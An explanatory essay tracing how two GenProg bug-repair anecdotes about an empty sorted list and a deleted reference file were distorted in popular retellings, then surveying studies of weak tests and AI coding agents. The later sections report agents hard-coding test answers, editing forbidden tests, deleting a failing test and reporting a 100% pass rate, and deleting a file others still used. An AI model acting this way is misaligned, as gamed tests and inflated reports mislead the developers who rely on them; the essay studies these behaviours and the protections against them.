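Shane published *When algorithms surprise us* on her blog, AI Weirdness, on 13 April 2018, about a month after the first version of the collection by Lehman and colleagues. She recommends the collection and retells about ten of her favourite anecdotes. Both GenProg stories appear under the heading "Destructive problem-solving", but she doesn't name GenProg, Weimer or Lincoln Laboratory.

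In her sorting story, an algorithm "supposed to sort a list of numbers" learned to delete the list, so that it was "no longer technically unsorted". Her version leaves out the repair and gives the algorithm the job of sorting, as Gabor and colleagues did seven years later.

The deletion is also new. Someone whose program returns an empty list presumably still has the original numbers, but deleting the list would destroy them. There would be no difference if the program sorted the list in place, overwriting the original, but Weimer's slide describes an output.

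The word "delete" may have come from the next item in the post, the deleted-file story. There, another algorithm had to minimize the difference between its own answers and the correct ones, and it "found where the answers were stored and deleted them". The post still tells the two stories separately, with different tasks, but in both the algorithm now deletes something. Or Shane may just have thought that deleting the list was a livelier way to say that it ended up empty.

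She jokingly titles the deleted-file story "Solving the Kobayashi Maru test", after the unwinnable training exercise in *Star Trek* that Kirk beats by reprogramming the simulator. Kirk did this deliberately, but nobody who took part in the GenProg work describes a program looking for the answers.

An accurate version would have fitted in the same space. Two weeks earlier, on 30 March 2018, Adrian Colyer summarized the paper by Lehman and colleagues on his blog and covered the sorting story in one sentence. He doesn't name GenProg either, but he says that an evolutionary algorithm was repairing a buggy program, that the tests checked only the order, and that the result was an empty list.

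### The interview and the book

Shane's *You Look Like a Thing and I Love You* came out on 5 November 2019. Eight days later, the technology news site Gizmodo published an interview with her, *What Makes AI So Weird, Good, and Evil*. The interview is the most prominent news version found of either story, and it includes only the sorting story.

In the interview, the AI "was told to eliminate sorting errors" and did so "by deleting the list entirely". This wording is slightly closer to the original than the blog post's. "Sorting errors" could mean mistakes in a sorting program, which GenProg had to fix, or numbers in the wrong order. The second reading fits better, since deleting a list of numbers doesn't remove a mistake from a program.

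The words "an AI" are in square brackets, so Gizmodo added them for clarity or to replace what Shane said. She may have named GenProg or just said "it". The interviewer then asks how to avoid such "negative consequences", and Shane turns to YouTube's recommendations and racial bias. The interview leaves out what the test checked and what the researchers did next.

In the book's first chapter, Shane uses "AI" for any machine learning algorithm and includes genetic algorithms, the family GenProg belongs to. This broad definition, which she states openly, helps explain why she would call GenProg an AI that "learned" something. The chapter also contains the saying "garbage in, garbage out", which Weimer used for the deleted file, but Shane applies it to flawed data.

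She also writes that a program doesn't need to be cunning to take a shortcut. AIs do it all the time, and "they just don't know any better". In the interview she says that even simple, early programs exploited flaws in their simulations. Someone who has read the chapter would probably take the claim that the algorithm "found" the answers as a figure of speech, but someone who has seen only the two sentences in the blog post might not.

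### Wikipedia's version of the sorting story

Wikipedia's article *Reward hacking* cites Shane's book for the story of a bug-fixing AI named GenProg. The article states that when GenProg had to prevent a list from containing sorting errors, it "simply truncated the list".

The footnote links to the Gizmodo interview, not the book. In the interview, Shane describes the sorting errors and the missing list, but she doesn't name GenProg or mention any truncation. She says her book includes a lens design 50 feet thick and a skin-cancer detector that had learned to recognize rulers, but she doesn't say it includes the sorting story. The footnote therefore confirms little more than that Shane told a story of this kind.

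Whoever wrote the passage must have had another source. It could have been the book itself or the 2018 collection, which names GenProg and which the editors cite for the deleted-file story a few lines later. The footnote to the interview has an access date of 22 June 2020, and five other footnotes in the article have 21 June. One editor probably added several of the examples over those two days, a month after the journal version of the collection appeared.

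"Truncated" is a poor substitute for "returned empty". To truncate a list is to cut off its end and keep the beginning, which isn't a reliable way to pass an order check. If a program cuts [3, 1, 2] to its first two numbers, it outputs [3, 1] and fails. For k different numbers in random order, the chance that they are already sorted is

1 / (1 × 2 × … × k)

The chance that randomly ordered numbers are already sorted is one in two for two numbers, one in six for three and one in 24 for four. A program that always kept the first two numbers would have about a one in a thousand chance of passing ten such tests. To be sure of passing, it would have to keep one number or none.

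The exception is a program that has already sorted the numbers correctly, because it can cut the result anywhere and the rest will still be in order. But GenProg started with a program that sorted some lists incorrectly.

The editor may have been using "truncate" as programmers sometimes do. Truncating a file can mean emptying it completely, and the database command "truncate" removes every row of a table. The sentence is nearly right in that sense, but few readers of a general encyclopaedia will know that meaning.

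### What "globally" adds

In the deleted-file story, Wikipedia's editors write that GenProg evaded a regression test, which checks that a program still behaves as it should after a change. The test compared the program's output with a file called "trusted-output.txt". In a March 2026 copy of the article *Reward hacking*, GenProg "simply globally deleted" that file. Later that year the editors moved "globally" to the end of the clause but didn't explain what it meant.

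"Globally" could mean that the program deleted every copy of the file on the computer, which no first-hand account supports. Programmers also call something global when every part of a system shares it. The editor may have meant this, since the altered programs shared the reference file and one deletion changed the scores of the others. But the passage doesn't mention any other programs, so a reader can't work this out.

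The collection that the editors cite for this story doesn't contain the file's name. The name appears on Weimer's slide, in Krakovna's list and in Boing Boing's copy of the list's entry, but the article cites none of these. Like Krakovna's entry, the article's account combines Weimer's version with the collection's, but it credits only the collection.

The passage is better on the remedy, which Shane leaves out. The editors add that people could patch such problems "on a case-by-case basis" after noticing them, which is more cautious than the collection's happy ending.

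The surrounding wording is less careful. The editors call the deletion one of GenProg's "misaligned strategies", though an accidental deletion is not really a strategy. They also open the article by defining reward hacking as something done by an AI trained with reinforcement learning, but GenProg uses simulated evolution.

### Boing Boing, a video and a newsletter

In 2018, Boing Boing reprinted Krakovna's deleted-file entry as one of eight examples. The item ends with the credit "via Kottke", meaning that Boing Boing found the list through the blogger Jason Kottke. The credit doesn't show whether Kottke had printed the GenProg entry himself.

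Boing Boing compares such systems to "the mischievous genies of legend" and says it is almost impossible not to suspect some of them of "perverse motives". It also introduces all eight cases as software trained on "a bunch of data", although GenProg worked from a faulty program and its tests. But Boing Boing copied the entry whole, so its readers got Weimer's own description of the test and the fix, which Shane's post and the Gizmodo interview don't include.

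Two Minute Papers, a YouTube channel that explains research to a general audience, covered the sorting story in *4 Experiments Where the AI Outsmarted Its Creators!* (2026). The date is for notes made from the video's captions, and the video may be older. According to the notes, the AI had to fix a faulty sorting program and "short-circuited" it to return an empty output. The collection uses the same verb, so the story probably came from there.

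The notes are accurate about the task and the trick but wrong about the test. According to them, the AI was "scored on correctness of output", but an empty output would have failed a correctness test for any list with numbers in it. The mistake may have come from the note-taker rather than the video.

*The artificial life lesson* (2026), a newsletter article for programmers, is the most faithful popular version that covers both stories, and one of the latest. It says that GenProg changed a sorting program to return an empty list because the tests measured only order, and that in a different experiment GenProg "produced a program that deleted the target file". Unlike Krakovna's entry, that wording correctly separates the repair tool from the program it altered. However, the article also says that GenProg "discovered" what the tests measured, which suggests that it had read them.

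### Which errors change the lesson

The sorting story changed as it passed from one version to the next:

empty list (collection, March 2018) → deleted list (Shane's post, April 2018, and interview, November 2019) → truncated list (Wikipedia, probably June 2020)

The deleted-file story reached general readers by at least three routes:

- Weimer's slide (2013) and the collection (March 2018) → Krakovna's list (2018) → Kottke → Boing Boing (2018)
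- the collection → Shane's post (April 2018)
- the collection's journal version (May 2020), with a file name from the slide or a copy of it → Wikipedia (date unknown)

The table compares the main popular versions. None of them mentions who ran the test.

| Version | System | Program under repair | What the test rewards | Behaviour | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting: AI Weirdness | "an algorithm" | None | A list that isn't unsorted | Deletes the list | None |
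| Sorting: Gizmodo | "an AI" | Unclear | No sorting errors | Deletes the list | None |
| Sorting: *Reward hacking* | GenProg | Unclear | No sorting errors | Truncates the list | Patches, case by case |
| Sorting: Two Minute Papers | An AI | Faulty sorting program | Correct output | Returns empty output | General advice to specify goals precisely |
| Deleted file: AI Weirdness | "Another algorithm" | None | Answers close to the correct ones | Finds and deletes the answers | None |
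| Deleted file: Boing Boing | GenProg | Not described | Output that matches text files | Deletes the files, outputs nothing | None |
| Deleted file: *Reward hacking* | GenProg | A "target program" | Output that matches one file | Deletes the file "globally" | Patches, case by case |

Some of these errors matter more than others because they lead readers to the wrong fix. GenProg's sorting program needed a test that its output contained the same numbers as its input. A reader told that the algorithm deleted the list would probably think of keeping a backup or removing its permission to delete things, and neither would have helped. "Truncated" is also inaccurate, but it would lead a reader to check the length of the output, which would have caught the empty list.

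The scoring error in the notes on the video looks minor but is worse, because it implies that a program can return nothing and still pass a test for the right answer. A reader could reasonably conclude that better tests are useless, when the problem was that nobody had tested for the right answer.

Describing the repair tool as a sorting algorithm preserves the point about the test but hides the practical danger, which is a broken program that passes its tests.

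Inaccurate retelling of the deleted-file story mostly reduces its value as evidence. Shane's wording still suggests the right precaution, which is to keep the answers where the program can't delete them. But she says the algorithm "found" the answers and deleted them "so it would get a perfect score", and someone looking for early cases of software that cheats on purpose could cite that. The accident that Schulte and colleagues reported in 2013 doesn't support such a claim.

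## Controlled studies that recorded similar behaviour

The popular versions add no evidence that either incident happened, and nobody seems to have tried to reproduce one. But researchers have re-examined hundreds of GenProg's published patches, and others have counted how often AI coding agents change or delete the tests used to evaluate them. These studies can't confirm the two incidents, but they show whether such incidents are unusual.

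### Patches that passed because the check was weak

In *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, Qi, Long and colleagues (2015) re-examined the patches behind GenProg's best-known result, the repair of 55 out of 105 bugs, along with patches from two related tools, RSRepair and AE. None of the programs being patched was a sorting program. The researchers worked in MIT's computer science department, not at Lincoln Laboratory.

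They ran each patched program on the inputs in its test suite and compared the outputs with the right answers. They called a patch plausible if every output was right, and correct if it really fixed the bug.

| Tool | Patches examined | Plausible | Plausible, but equivalent to one deletion | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg | 414 | 110 | 104 | 5 |
| RSRepair | 120 | 44 | 37 | 4 |
| AE | 54 | 27 | 22 | 3 |

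GenProg generated plausible patches for 18 of the 55 bugs, and correct patches for two of those 18. For the other 37 bugs, every patch that GenProg had accepted gave a wrong output on at least one test input. The three repairs that did well in Weimer's lecture slides were evidently not representative of the rest.

Many tests did not check the program's output, so a patch could pass them and still produce wrong results. For libtiff, a set of tools for image files, 73 of the 78 test scripts checked only that the program exited with code zero. GenProg reported 155 patches for libtiff, and 137 of them gave wrong output. A program that did nothing and exited normally would have passed most of those scripts, much as an empty output passes a test that checks only whether the output is sorted.

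PHP had a stranger problem. Its developers had written their test script in PHP, and GenProg's harness ran that script on the patched version of PHP. A damaged interpreter was therefore running its own examination, and the harness accepted the patch even if the interpreter crashed. Of 167 accepted PHP patches, 138 were implausible. (The paper also gives a total of 196, but only 167 agrees with its other counts.)

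Weimer described the PHP crashes in his 2013 talk, and Qi and colleagues later published the line of code responsible, which kept only the exit code. So outsiders have confirmed one of the mishaps he described alongside the sorting story. This makes him a more credible witness, but it provides no evidence about Lincoln Laboratory.

The most relevant finding for the sorting story is that 104 of the 110 patches had the same effect as deleting one statement or block, or inserting one "return" or "exit". Typically, only one test used the broken feature, and the patch removed that feature. Patches for one bug in the compression tool gzip left it unable to decompress "non-zero files". Qi and colleagues then built Kali, a tool that could only remove functionality. It found plausible patches for 27 of the bugs, compared with GenProg's 18, and correct patches for three, compared with GenProg's two.

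A patch that stopped a sorting program from producing output would therefore have been typical of GenProg. This is a good reason to believe the story, and a stronger one than its inclusion in a "fact-checked" collection.

The same study gives less support to the story's happy ending, in which better tests led to a working program. Qi and colleagues corrected the scripts, added tests, and repeated every GenProg run that had produced an incorrect patch. This produced 13 new patches, all incorrect. After they added two more tests to expose those, GenProg produced no patches.

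One likely reason is that GenProg's possible edits rarely included a correct repair. A rival system's possible edits included correct patches for 20 of the 105 bugs, and GenProg could have produced only three of those patches. Small programs may be different, because in earlier papers on the original GenProg, the only two bugs with correct patches were in examples of fewer than 30 lines. If Lincoln Laboratory used a short exercise program, better tests could well have led to a correct repair.

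Long and Martin Rinard, another co-author, were building competing repair tools, and the paper is scathing about the effort spent on GenProg. But the authors published tests that expose the incorrect patches, so anyone who doubts the counts can check them.

In *The Evolution of Automated Software Repair* (2025), GenProg's creators Le Goues, Nguyen and colleagues accept that tests are partial specifications, and that somebody can always write a program that passes the tests but doesn't meet the unwritten requirements behind them. They don't tell either story. They argue that the usual modern standard for judging a repair, comparison with the developer's own fix, is probably too strict. For example, one GenProg patch for openldap, a directory server, removed a faulty loop and so limited request tags to 127. The developers' fix had no such limit, but openldap defines only 30 tags, so the two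 versions behave identically in practice.

They also still defend deleting functionality in some cases, such as when a security hole is severe and nobody is available to fix it properly. That seems right for a rarely used function, such as the one GenProg disabled in PHP. But their argument is about the repairs in their 2012 journal paper, and it doesn't justify a patch that gives wrong answers on its own test inputs. It also wouldn't justify breaking the sorting program, whose only function was to sort.

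### Agents that change or delete their tests

The closest modern parallels to the deleted-file story come from coding agents, which use a language model to edit files and run commands. For the EvilGenie benchmark, Gabor and colleagues gave 154 hard programming-contest problems to OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code and Google's Gemini CLI, all running models from 2025. Each agent had ten minutes per problem and could change anything in its folder, which contained the problem, a solution template, a file of test cases and the script that ran them.

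Gabor and colleagues withheld up to ten test cases per problem, checked whether the agent had edited the test files, and had language models judge the solutions. A person reviewed the flagged cases. Nine problems were flawed, mostly because their tests rejected answers that the problem allowed. The table gives the results for the other 145.

| Outcome | Codex | Claude Code | Gemini CLI |
|---|---|---|---|
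| Honest and correct | 77.2% | 42.1% | 58.6% |
| Honest but incorrect | 21.4% | 35.2% | 37.2% |
| Wrote in answers to known tests | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0% |
| Changed the test files before passing | 0% | 0% | 0.7% |
| Used a shortcut that works only for some inputs | 0.7% | 20.7% | 0% |
| Deleted a test file after passing | 0% | 0% | 3.4% |

The 0.7% is one problem, in which Gemini CLI removed the time limit from the test script after a run had failed. Its final solution was still correct and worked with the original script. The 3.4% is five problems, in which the deletions came after the solution had passed. Gabor and colleagues suspect that training to tidy up temporary files caused these deletions, which they class as undesirable behaviour but not as reward hacking.

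The essential feature of the GenProg story is a broken program that gets full marks because a file is missing, and none of those five file deletions had that effect. No agent touched the test files on the nine flawed problems, although Codex hard-coded known answers for four of them, Claude Code for three and Gemini CLI for two.

The newest comparable result is from *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Roth, Bercovich and Efroni, August 2026), which ran EvilGenie on four newer models: GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2. None of them reward hacked in more than 2% of its 100 samples. That figure includes every kind of reward hacking, so none tampered with the tests more often than that.

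The same four models cheated on 78% to 100% of the tasks in another benchmark, *ImpossibleBench*. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) created it by changing tests to contradict the instructions, so an agent can pass only by breaking the rules. In their own experiments, GPT-5 passed 76% of one set of tasks based on real software bugs. On a related set, more than 79% of the cheating by Claude models and Qwen3-Coder consisted of changing the tests, which the instructions forbade.

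These cases match the deleted-file story better than EvilGenie's do, because the interference produced a false pass. But the high rates come from tasks with no honest solution, so they would be a very bad estimate of how often agents interfere in ordinary work.

In a small experiment reported in *cs2881r week 8 when agents prefer hacking to failure*, four models had to sort lists within a time limit. None cheated when the limit was achievable, but they cheated in 34 of 48 runs when it was not. Some of the prompts threatened them with shutdown, which may have raised the number. The experiment differs from the GenProg story because its tests checked the answers as well as the time.

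Studies of more ordinary tasks find much less:

- *OWE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long engineering tasks, recorded attempts to exploit the task or its grader in 38 of 2,912 trials, or 1.3%. Tampering with the grader never raised a score, because the grader used its own clean copy of the source code and the checks.
- *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) followed four coding agents through 504 steps of routine work. They edited test files in 445 steps, as the tasks required, but the edited tests never passed code that the original tests failed.
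- *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined agents' fixes for slow software. Of 472 fixes that changed test files, three removed tests.

The last of these studies also found agents replacing reference output files. Most of the test files that Codex modified were reference outputs it had regenerated in a single project. Developers do this too whenever the correct output changes, so it isn't evidence of cheating. But it has the same weakness as GenProg's missing file, because a program will always match an answer just copied from its own output.

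*Practical Limits of Autonomous Test Repair* (2026) describes an agent repairing a set of tests. After failing several times to fix one, it removed that test and reported a 100% pass rate for the rest. This is the closest modern match to the deleted-file story, but both are single incidents and don't show how often the behaviour occurs.

Other published figures are much larger, but they measure something broader. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports how often agents cheat in any way across 25 scenarios, and Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, gives a range from 0.8% to 62.8%. In one of Faisal's examples, an agent asked to free up disk space deleted a large file that another team was still using, but the file had nothing to do with a test.

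### Two routes to a deleted file

These rates do not estimate how often a GenProg variant would delete its reference file. A coding agent can list the files in its folder, read the test script and write a command that deletes a file by name. GenProg could do none of this, so its variants could delete a file only by accident.

In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) tested 13 models on tasks with an available shortcut and found exploits in up to 13.9% of runs. Among the models that show their reasoning, 72% of the exploits came with an explicit justification, usually one that presented the shortcut as sensible problem-solving. GenProg variants produce no reasoning, so the models' stated motives don't show why a variant deleted anything.

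The two cases are more alike in how the harness can be protected. Thaman reduced the average exploit rate from 6.5% to 0.8% with measures that included protecting the evaluation files and limiting what agents could read, with almost no loss of successful work. Keeping the answers out of a program's reach works whether the program is following a plan or was produced by a random edit.

GenProg's own PHP patches are better evidence for the deleted-file story than any of the agents. Like the variant in that story, they came from random edits, and the altered program could damage the software that was judging it. The PHP patches and the code that accepted them survive, but nobody has published the variant that deleted the test files.

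The sorting trick would be easy to test. Somebody could give GenProg a faulty sorting program and a test that checks only order, run it a hundred times and count the empty outputs. A high count would show that GenProg often produces the trick, but only a record from the time could show that it did so for Lincoln Laboratory.
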